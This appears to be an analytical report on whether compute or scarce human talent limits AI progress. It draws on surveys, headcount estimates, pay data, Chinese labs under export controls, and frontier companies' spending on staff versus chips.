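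However, the growth in training compute may have kept progress going. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that research effort and compute grew together, so an estimate may credit researchers with gains that rising compute made possible. Its example is the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Steady progress while compute was growing does not show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

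### Newer models, and the experiment that is missing

In a 2026 paper with Cunningham and others, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive and do not rely on the formula. They argue that nobody can write down the right function, because nobody understands well enough how people, AI systems and compute combine. They say it is enough to know how much research effort would rise now if one input rose by 1%. For a company that spends its money efficiently, this equals the input's share of spending.

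Researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to one estimate. If the same share holds for research as a whole, 10% more researchers would raise research effort by about 3%, and 10% more of everything else, mostly compute, would raise it by about 7%.

If a company spends efficiently, an extra dollar brings as much progress whether it goes to chips or to hiring, because otherwise the company would move money from one to the other. It therefore has no reason to favor chips over hiring, and neither is a binding constraint at the prices it pays. An input can become one only when money does not quickly buy more of it, as with memory chips that take more than a year to arrive or researchers whose judgment few others share.

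Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to use AI systems in place of the extra people, and cheapest to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would help to show how much weight researchers and computing power each have, but not how well one can replace the other. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 38% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, by 41% at 1 and by 47% at 2.58. Few managers could distinguish between these increases. The differences become large only with ten or a hundred times as much labour, which no laboratory has tried with human researchers.

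Compute can also limit progress after the research is finished. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and on training compute T:

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100, but improving it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. The better algorithms are useless until the company has enough compute to train a model with them. They present this as an extreme case of Gundlach and colleagues' finding about methods that work best at scale. But they also suggest that researchers may have found so many of these methods because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have looked for different ones if compute had been fixed.

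People can be the bottleneck even when compute is plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many tasks that are complements, some of which only people can do. More compute speeds up the tasks that AI systems can handle, but the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The model concerns AI systems that take over research labour and deliberately leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot be used to determine whether researchers or compute is the tighter limit.

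### What researchers say limits them

Several groups have asked researchers what holds up their projects. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people in the United States who had published in leading AI journals or conferences or had technical jobs in industry. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29% in industry.

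Of survey respondents, 90% rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings show only that talent is necessary. Respondents' spending priorities are a better test of what limits progress. If a project's budget doubled, about half would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute.

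They had also turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they did not have enough compute, and on this measure there was no significant difference between shortages of compute and of researchers.

The same people gave compute the most credit for the progress of the field as a whole, though they expected this to change:

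| Source of progress | Strongly agree it drove the past decade | Strongly agree it will drive the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey that included a similar question. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. It asked some of them to estimate how much less progress there would have been if only half as much of a given input had been available over the past decade.

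The respondents thought AI progress would have been reduced most if the cost of computing had fallen half as much, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. The estimates were fairly even across the five inputs, which also included funding and work on training data. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against cheap computing being the dominant cause of progress. Suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

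Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) interviewed five current or former employees of the leading companies in March 2024, and they were more worried about compute. They imagined each colleague replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In this scenario, compute would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough extra to run the copies.

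Most of the five named the time that experiments take to run as the main obstacle. Their estimates of the overall effect varied widely:

| Researcher | Progress without the copies | Time it would take with them | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
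| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

If labour and compute have equal weights, 900 times the labour multiplies research effort by about 5 at an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, by 10 at 0.83, by 30 at 1 and by almost 300 at 2.58. All five estimates of the speed-up are below 30. If progress were proportional to effort, they would imply an elasticity below 1, meaning that researchers and compute are complements. But duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would also lower the speed-up, so the estimates are also consistent with an elasticity of 1 or more.

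They disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that good researchers already choose nearly as well as possible, while another expected better prioritization to speed up a project by a factor of 10 to 100. Several thought the time people spend writing code usually limits small experiments. One described fine-tuning, which uses little compute to retrain a finished model for a special purpose, as limited more by talent than by compute.

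### Why the answers differ

The surveys and interviews conflict less than they seem to, because the people in them do different work. University researchers can choose problems that suit the available hardware. One CSET respondent wrote of deliberately doing this and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of such projects. Employees of frontier companies, by contrast, have to improve a particular very large model.

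CSET's results support this explanation. The respondents who used the most compute were the most concerned about getting enough of it, and CSET reports that they more often chose it as their first priority for extra money. Industry and university researchers as groups hardly differed, but most people in industry do not train frontier models either. The survey's top category was more than 500,000 chip-hours for a respondent's most compute-intensive project, and so few people chose it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the one below. DeepSeek-V3, which used little compute for a frontier model, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Gelles and colleagues say that compute was holding back progress towards more general models, though this affected only a small minority of researchers.

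The respondents who expected compute to matter less in the coming decade answered CSET's survey in mid-2022, before ChatGPT and the race to build ever larger models that followed. Soon after publishing the survey, CSET announced an event, *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, and said that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. That growth has not slowed much since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about five times a year.

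Finally, CSET asked what people lacked in their current work, while Forethought asked what they would lack if labour were suddenly 900 times as plentiful. Almost any input becomes scarce when another grows that much, so Forethought's interviews are mainly evidence of what would limit a laboratory full of AI researchers, and less so of what limits laboratories staffed by people. One interviewee did say that experiments were already queuing for compute at the time.

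The five interviews are therefore more relevant to building frontier models than CSET's 410 answers. But Forethought found all five interviewees through its own professional contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress.

### China: many researchers and fewer chips

US export controls have created something close to a natural experiment. They reduced Chinese companies' access to compute without removing their researchers, and China has a large share of the world's elite AI researchers by the Carnegie Endowment's count. Chinese models should be about as good as American ones if researchers can easily replace compute, and far behind if every researcher needs a fixed amount of it.

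Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released.

By a rough calculation, a company three months behind the leader is about where it would be with the leader's methods and half the compute. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and by one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together these are equivalent to 15 times as much compute a year, or about twice as much in three months (15^0.25 ≈ 2).

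Chinese companies seem to have much less than half the computing power of their American rivals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about a fourteenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. With equal methods, a company with 14 times less computing power would be almost a year behind, or about eight months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate on the list. By the first calculation, something is making up for a roughly sevenfold shortage of computing power.

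The true shortage may be smaller, because this comparison uses two data centres rather than the actual training runs, and because Chinese developers also have Nvidia chips from before the controls or versions that complied with them. Part of the remaining factor may come from researchers who found ways to use less compute, as DeepSeek's did when they designed V3.

Distillation from American models is the other main explanation. If it saves as much compute as Epoch AI guesses, it could account for most of a factor of seven. In that case, the small gap would be weak evidence of what Chinese researchers can do with few chips, because American companies would have supplied part of the compute through the models they trained.

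Distillation can't explain all of the Chinese developers' progress. DeepSeek's engineers had to work out for themselves how to divide a network over chips with slow connections, because a model's answers don't contain that information. Chinese developers would also have little reason to use so much of their compute for experiments if copying were enough.

Even without distillation, Chinese companies would benefit from being second, as DeepSeek did when it followed OpenAI's o1 with R1. The three-month gap therefore shows that good researchers can follow the frontier closely with much less compute. Whether they could also advance it as quickly would become clear only if a Chinese company took the lead and had nobody left to learn from.

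## How many people have the skills

Chinese companies have stayed close to the leaders with far less computing power, probably partly because they have many good researchers. Such people are hard to count in any country. Unlike doctors, AI researchers need no licence, and official statistics group the people who lead training runs with many other programmers and scientists. Anyone estimating their number has to count something else, such as the names on a paper, the users of a website or a company's whole staff.

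Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give estimates for groups of very different sizes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Inspectors would have to keep track of researchers who might break such a ban, so the paper estimates how many there are.

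| Group | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | One insider's guess |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Names credited on six models, rounded up |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source given |
| Employees of the relevant hardware companies | About a million | The entire staff of ten companies |
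| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of websites, students on a course, software developers |

The smaller groups are only partly contained in the larger ones. Most hardware employees have never attended an AI conference, and many have no technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues expect that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to ban. In his later paper on verification, Scher calls tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

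### People who can lead a frontier training run

The estimate of hundreds relies on a remark David Luan made in an August 2025 interview, *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, when he ran Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan said there were probably fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to train a frontier model. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team that already had enough people from the first group.

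Other insiders have given similar numbers for slightly different skills. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist writes of once hearing from an AI technologist that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. In early 2024 Naveen Rao, who led generative AI at the software company Databricks, estimated that perhaps a couple of hundred people had high-level experience of training large language models, according to Fortune (2024). That December, in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), he agreed that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model. A year later, Fortune (2025) cited unnamed insiders as saying that fewer than 1,000 people could push the frontier on their own.

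In China, a recruiter called York says 200 people could lead large-scale pre-training, according to 华尔街见闻. A human resources employee at ByteDance said the company listed a few hundred names when it began searching for core researchers in 2024. That list is the closest thing here to a count, but it includes only people ByteDance wanted to hire, not everyone who could do the job.

The other numbers are guesses, because nobody has published a list of names or a test for who counts. In the interviews with Rao and Luan, the figure of 1,000 came from the interviewer, and both men agreed that the true number was lower. Rao's two answers, fewer than 1,000 and a couple of hundred, are compatible. York's figure of 200 people in China alone conflicts with Luan's figure of 150 worldwide, if they mean the same skill. York may have a lower standard in mind, as most Chinese companies train on fewer chips.

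Many of these people also have a reason to favor low estimates. Luan and Rao were hiring researchers and defending what companies paid for them, and York earns fees for moving researchers between companies. The Brookings article argues that AI researchers have unusual power over their employers, a claim that is more convincing if there are very few researchers.

Such people may also be scarce because there have been few large training runs. According to 华尔街见闻, only a handful of Chinese companies have enough chips for anyone to gain experience of training on ten thousand at once, and few of their employees direct the runs. Suppose 20 companies in the world can afford a frontier run, and ten people at each make the main decisions. Then 200 people will have this experience, even if many others could have learned the job. If the lack of runs is what limits their number, building more data centres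 would also increase the number of experienced people.

Luan gave another reason why the group at the top stays small. The makers of a word processor can give one programmer the save button and another the cloud storage, but every decision about a model affects the same set of weights. A change in pre-training can spoil something that a colleague is doing in post-training. In a team of n people, the number of pairs whose work might clash is

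n × (n − 1) ÷ 2,

which is 45 for a team of ten and 4,950 for a team of a hundred. Luan therefore recommends tiny teams with a great deal of compute. He expects more people to learn the work, but thinks the best-funded projects will still have only a limited number of places. The lab where he was trying this did not last. Luan left Amazon in February 2026, and the company has since closed it, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*.

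A company can lose many senior people and recover. ByteDance's model group, Seed, lost nearly 70 core technical staff in 2025 but still competes with China's other leading developers. That would be hard to explain if Chinese AI depended on 200 almost irreplaceable people. However, 华尔街见闻 does not say how many of those who left had led training runs, and ByteDance keeps spare teams in its most important areas.

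### The staff of the leading companies

For technical staff, Scher and colleagues added up the people credited on six models:

| Model | People credited |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 168 |
| Total | 2,708 |

They rounded this up to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish comparable lists. Google credits more people than OpenAI and the three Chinese companies combined, perhaps because it used more people or shares credit more freely. The lists span about a year and a half, so someone who moved from Google to OpenAI in that time could appear twice.

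The companies have grown since. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley's *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 5,000 in June, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026). These totals include salespeople, lawyers and office staff, and neither source gives a figure for researchers.

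The job advertisements that Denain and Hutcheson counted in March 2026 allow a rough calculation. If each company's staff had the same mix of roles as its vacancies, the numbers would be:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All employees | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Research | 315 (7%) | 600 (12%) |
| Sales and related work | 1,260 (28%) | 1,550 (31%) |

The research figures are almost certainly too low. Both companies started with research and hired most of their salespeople later, so researchers probably make up a larger share of their existing staff than of their vacancies. OpenAI credited 470 people on GPT-5 alone, though some were engineers. Vacancies are a better guide to new staff. If the 3,500 people OpenAI plans to add matched the March vacancies, only about 245 would be researchers. OpenAI could therefore nearly double in size while adding few people who invent new methods.

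### Who publishes at the leading conference

Conference attendance is a poor measure of skill because anyone with a ticket is counted. NeurIPS (2025), which runs one of the field's main conferences, reports that attendance rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 19,756 in 2024. The highest attendance in that period was 22,823 in 2020, when the pandemic moved the conference online. Reaching 70,000 people would take about three and a half conferences the size of the 2024 one with no one attending twice, but many researchers go to several each year.

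NeurIPS authors are a more selective group. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied the 25,677 people behind the 5,823 papers that NeurIPS accepted for 2025. They traced the careers of about 40% of them, or 10,280 people according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), and compared the results with an earlier study of the 2022 conference. The exact shares by workplace come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

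| | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors who work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Authors who work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those China-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

If the shares hold for all 25,677 authors, about 10,400 work in China and 8,800 in the United States. The United States still attracts more researchers than it loses, with a net gain of 2,145 in the sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

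With more than 10,000 people in the sample, chance alone could move these shares by only about one percentage point. The larger risk is that the people in the sample differ from those missing from it. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data come from OpenReview, a website where researchers submit papers and enter their own career histories. Ma and Yang used AI tools to process these histories, and people checked the results. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully, the sample will contain too many of them. China's 6.4-point lead in the sample would disappear overall if the United States led by about 4.3 points among the missing 60% (0.4 × 6.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 4.3).

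The comparison over time has a similar weakness. Earlier editions used small random samples, with only 675 people for the 2019 conference (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A random sample of that size can be wrong by nearly four points. China's gain of more than 13 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but part of it could come from the change of method. The Economist analysed the 2025 conference independently and found that 51% of authors had started out in China, compared with Carnegie's 57%.

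NeurIPS authors have become a less exclusive group. The conference accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025. Ma and Yang call these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but their number depends partly on how many papers the organizers have room for.

### Does a paper show that someone can build a frontier model?

Ma and Yang argue that these authors are the people most likely to advance the technology. Some evidence supports this. Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory developed residual connections, which are now part of nearly every large model, and published the method at a conference. 华尔街见闻 reports that recruiters in China search the author lists of leading conferences because the people they want rarely advertise themselves on job sites. A paper is thus reasonable evidence that somebody can do machine learning research, and companies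 use it that way.

Having written a NeurIPS paper is weak evidence that someone can run a large training job. Many NeurIPS papers are about theory or small experiments, and Barnett found that half of the innovations he studied needed no more than eight H100s. Papers at the 2025 conference had more than four authors on average, and some of those authors may have contributed little. Even if all of York's 200 people were among the 10,400 authors working in China, they would be only about 2% of that group.

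Counting papers also misses people who no longer publish. In 2022 Google employed more of the researchers in Carnegie's study than any other institution. By 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University had overtaken it, although Google is a leading developer of frontier models and neither university is. As companies keep more of their methods secret, the study increasingly measures strength in university research.

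The people who build frontier models at one company can be very unlike the authors at a conference. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15% of GPT-5's contributors, or about 70 of 470, had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Among NeurIPS authors, 57% had a first degree from China. Some difference is to be expected because OpenAI hires mostly in the United States. At Meta's superintelligence laboratory, half of the original team came from China, according to a leaked list.

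A broader count gives China a much larger lead. Digital Science, a company that tracks scientific publications, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that China has more than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. By this measure China has 3.6 researchers for every American one, compared with 1.2 among NeurIPS authors, who meet a higher standard. Neither count separates out the small group that leads frontier training runs.

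### Chip workers and the shortages their employers forecast

Scher and colleagues' estimate of a million hardware employees is their least precise figure. The ten companies they list employ 896,000 people, but that counts all staff, not just chip designers. More than half of them, 471,000, work for Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones and many other products. The figure of 125,000 for Intel dates from 2023, and the company has since cut tens of thousands of jobs. But the list also leaves out Google's TPU designers, for whom the group found no number, and companies such as Broadcom and Amazon. Scher and colleagues suspect that only a few thousand researchers in the industry are crucial.

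Nobody has a good worldwide count of people who can design an AI accelerator. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 80,000 computer hardware engineers, but many of them work on circuit boards, routers or other equipment. Designing a single chip takes far fewer people, as OpenAI's team of about 40 shows.

Forecasts of a shortage concern the whole semiconductor industry:

| Forecast | Area | Prediction |
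| --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte (2022) | World | More than a million additional skilled workers needed by 2030 |
| Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics (2023) | United States | 67,000 jobs at risk of going unfilled by 2030 |
| McKinsey (2024) | United States | 59,000 to 146,000 too few engineers and technicians by 2029 |

All three figures come from the industry or from consultancies that sell services to it. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents American chip companies and used its forecast to call for more public spending on training and rules that let more foreign graduates stay. Deloitte's figure of a million is a forecast of demand, so it includes workers whom existing schools and universities would supply.

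The association expected the American industry to grow from 345,000 jobs to 460,000 by 2030. Assuming that students would keep completing the relevant degrees at the current rate, it estimated that 67,000 of the 115,000 new jobs would lack a qualified candidate. But if employers raised pay, some students and workers in other fields would retrain, so the forecast applies only if nobody responds to the shortage. Intel's job cuts have also made experienced people available to other employers.

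Few of the unfilled jobs would involve designing accelerators. The association expected 39% of them to be for technicians, most of whom need two years of college or less, and 26%, or about 17,000, to be for engineers with a master's degree or doctorate. A shortage of technicians could delay new American factories, as happened to TSMC in Arizona, but it would have less effect on the supply of AI chips in the near future, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

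### Programmers and physicists

There are far more programmers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 47 million professional software developers in 2025. The research firm SlashData published the same total that year, but its total included students and amateurs. It put professionals at about 36.5 million. By either estimate, there are several thousand developers for every member of the technical staff at the top AI companies.

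To estimate how many people have basic AI knowledge, Scher and colleagues cite the eight million users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's online machine learning course. These figures may include people who opened an account but never trained a model, or who dropped out of the course after a week. They leave out people who learned elsewhere, including many in China, where Hugging Face is normally inaccessible.

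There is no reliable count of performance engineers. Nvidia claimed about six million developers for its CUDA system in 2025, but most of them use kernels that other people wrote. Rao treats performance engineering as a separate skill from AI research. He expects the number of people who can build and manage the necessary systems to grow, while top researchers remain rare. A headcount would be of little use even if there were one, because one engineer's code can be used so widely. Rao says that every answer from OpenAI's models runs through code written by a former colleague of his, now at OpenAI, whom he describes as arguably the best GPU programmer in the world.

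Physicists are easier to count because they have a recognized degree. The American Institute of Physics records roughly 2,000 new doctorates a year in the United States, which would add up to about 60,000 people over thirty years. If OpenAI filled all 245 research posts in the earlier calculation with new physicists, it would hire about one in eight of that year's new American doctorates. Laboratories could not all do this for long, but they don't need to, because people from other quantitative fields can do the same work. According to 凤凰网, Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, and American universities awarded about 500,000.

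The table gives the best available number for each skill. The numbers cannot be added up, because many people have several of these skills and the counts cover different years and countries.

| Skill | Number of people | Who counted, and how | What the number misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading a frontier training run | About 100 to 1,000 | Insiders, by guesswork | People who could do it but never had the chips |
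| Helping to build frontier models | About 5,000 in 2025 | Scher and colleagues, from names credited on models | Growth since then, and people no company credits |
| Machine learning research | 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment, from accepted papers | Company researchers who don't publish, and authors at other conferences |
| Performance engineering | Unknown, but far below six million | Nvidia, from users of its software | Which of them can write a fast kernel |
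| Ordinary programming | 36.5 million professionals | SlashData, by estimate | How good they are |
| Physics | About 2,000 new US doctorates a year | American Institute of Physics, from university records | Other countries, and physicists who have changed fields |
| Chip design and manufacture | About a million, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial | Scher and colleagues, from whole-company totals | Who works on AI chips, and several companies that design them |
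| Subject knowledge | More than five million in one broker's network, about 30,000 active each week | Mercor, from its own records | Experts who have never signed up |

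## What pay, hiring and retraining show about scarcity

Headcounts alone cannot show whether a skill is scarce, because a hundred people with it may be plenty if employers need only fifty. Pay shows how hard employers compete for the skill, and careers show how quickly more people can learn it. But much of the press reporting on famous researchers' pay relies on unnamed sources, and some of it describes offers that nobody accepted.

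### What people earn

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to rebuild its AI team by hiring from rivals. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion if he earned the highest bonuses and Meta's shares did very well. Meta disputed this account. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which relays the Journal's reporting, Tulloch refused the offer but joined a few months later for undisclosed pay. Yet Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, writes that Meta recruited a researcher, evidently Tulloch, with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

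Other figures from that summer are just as uncertain. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said Meta had offered his staff $100 million signing bonuses, but one researcher who moved to Meta publicly denied getting one. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years.

Company accounts and official statistics are more reliable:

| Who | Pay | Basis |
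| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulloch, 2025 | Up to $1.5 billion in total | Press report of an offer he refused |
| Deitke, 2025 | About $250 million over four years | Press report |
| Standout researchers, early 2025 | $5 million a year or more | A venture capitalist writing for Brookings |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | $1.28 million a year | Calculated from the company's filing |
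| Performance engineers at Anthropic, late 2025 | $280,000 to $850,000 a year, before shares | Job advertisements |
| US physicists, 2024 | $166,000 a year | Official median |
| US computer hardware engineers, 2024 | $155,000 a year | Official median |
| US software developers, 2024 | $133,000 a year | Official median |

The Anthropic average comes from the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The company had about 5,300 employees and spent $1.7 billion on them in three months, including benefits and payroll taxes. Share awards accounted for $1.1 billion of this, according to 凤凰网's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026). Without them, the average falls to about $450,000 a year, still more than three times what a typical American software developer earns. But the average includes salespeople and office staff, so part of the difference reflects how fast the company is growing rather than how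 rare its employees' skills are.

Median pay for hardware engineers, who include chip designers, is only about 17% higher than for software developers. This doesn't suggest a severe shortage of hardware designers, although a median wouldn't show a shortage among the few who can lead the design of an accelerator. Performance engineers are paid much more. The top salary Anthropic advertised for them was close to what it offered researchers, which fits the evidence that good kernels are hard to write.

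In China, high pay has spread well beyond the stars. 华尔街见闻 describes a ladder, based mainly on recruiters and unnamed employees:

| Group | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars | How many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at the very top | About 100 million a year | $15 million | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known senior researchers | More than 10 million a year | $1.5 million | 10 to 20 at each large company |
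| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million a year or more | $750,000 | Dozens at each company |
| Ordinary researchers | 2 to 3 million a year | $300,000 to $450,000 | The largest group |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 a day | $750 to $900 a day | Not stated |

Doctoral interns now earn about 10,000 yuan in two days, which was a month's pay two years earlier. One researcher said the minimum pay an ordinary colleague would accept had doubled in a year, from about one million yuan to two million. The number of researchers almost certainly did not fall in that time, so the change must have come from demand. Tencent had begun to hire aggressively, and several start-ups had raised money or listed their shares. A shortage of people who have led large training runs cannot by itself explain why interns' pay rose so much, because interns have never led one.

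### Why one person can be worth $20 million

Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on compute for research, and one researcher finds ways to get 1% more out of it. That is worth

1% × $2,000,000,000 = $20,000,000 a year.

A researcher who makes a laboratory's computing 1% more productive would be worth $2 million if the laboratory spends $200 million on chips. A tenfold rise in that spending can therefore make researchers ten times as valuable without any change in their number or abilities. By this reasoning, it would make sense for a company with $25 billion of research compute to offer a researcher $250 million a year for making that compute 1% more productive.

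A person's value to a company is an upper limit on their pay. An engineer who raised utilization from 40% to 50% would get 25% more work out of the chips, which on a $2 billion budget is worth $500 million a year. Performance engineers earn far less than that, perhaps because teams usually produce such gains, or because someone else could have achieved them. If thousands of people could provide a 1% improvement, they would compete for the job until its pay fell close to what they could earn elsewhere. So very high pay suggests that employers think few people can do the work.

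High pay does not show that people limit progress more than chips do. If two laboratories bid for the researcher in the first example, their pay could rise to nearly $20 million. But $20 million would buy 1% more compute, so at that price neither people nor chips are the binding constraint.

Companies can also spend money on hiring to weaken a competitor. An unnamed person at a large Chinese company told 36Kr that the company was trying to hire a competitor's ten most important people. If they refused, it would encourage them to start their own companies and help them find investors, since either outcome would weaken the competitor. Such spending raises pay without adding researchers, and it may slow the field as a whole.

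Bidding can also push pay too high, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Nobody knows exactly how much a researcher will contribute, so the company that offers the most is likely to have overestimated it.

### What Anthropic spends on people and on chips

Anthropic's accounts allow a comparison of its staff and compute costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026, and its *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the earlier compute figure. The 2025 staff figure is calculated from the 486% growth rate that Anthropic reported.

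| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | $0.54 billion | $3.15 billion | 5.9 times |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Compute for each dollar spent on staff | $4.34 | $2.84 | |

Anthropic spends far more on compute than on people, but its staff costs have grown faster. Share awards account for $1.9 billion of the increase, and their cost depends on the company's valuation as well as on how many people it hires. Without that $1.9 billion, staff costs would have risen 2.3-fold, more slowly than spending on compute. The faster growth in staff costs is therefore not clear evidence that people are becoming the scarcer input.

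Neither row isolates research spending. The compute bill includes the chips used to answer customers' questions, and the staff bill includes the sales team. Both also leave out training runs that an outside supplier of chips or data may have paid for. The ratio of 2.84 is therefore a poor guide to how a research group divides its budget.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025 on compute and infrastructure, according to a Reuters report on the draft prospectus, cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026).

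Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 is more direct evidence that chips were scarce. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, nearly three times its whole staff bill for the quarter. The company said this compute cost significantly more than the same capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic probably paid this premium because it could not get enough chips quickly any other way. But its revenue grew by 47% that quarter, so it may have needed many of these chips for customers rather than for research.

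Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo says they cover roughly two decades. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's staff would cost about $136 billion over twenty years. The comparison is loose because the number of employees will change, and because a company can reserve a data centre years ahead while its researchers can resign at any time.

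### How long it takes to learn the work

Leading laboratories hire many people who have never worked in machine learning. Anthropic has told applicants that about half of its technical staff had no machine learning experience when they joined. OpenAI runs a six-month paid residency for researchers from fields such as physics and mathematics, and for programmers who want to move into AI. Under the third of the four tests for a binding constraint, retraining outsiders is a sign that experienced people are hard to find, but it also shows that the shortage can ease.

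Some programmers have retrained in machine learning in under a year. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been a software engineer, wrote in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* (2019) that he made little progress for three years, then succeeded in about nine months once he was willing to be a beginner again. Tom Brown, another programmer, has said that he studied on his own for about six months before joining OpenAI. About four years after joining, he was the first-named author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3.

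Yao went straight from postdoctoral physics research at Berkeley to Anthropic and says he saw his research affect a frontier model immediately. People have also come to AI from finance. Liang Wenfeng ran a Chinese hedge fund that traded by computer before he founded DeepSeek in 2023, and the company released its V3 model about a year and a half later.

A newcomer can therefore do useful work within months, but leading the work takes longer. David Luan, the former head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that reaching the frontier takes three to four years, which is consistent with Brown's career. However, all of these people succeeded, and those who tried and failed rarely write about it.

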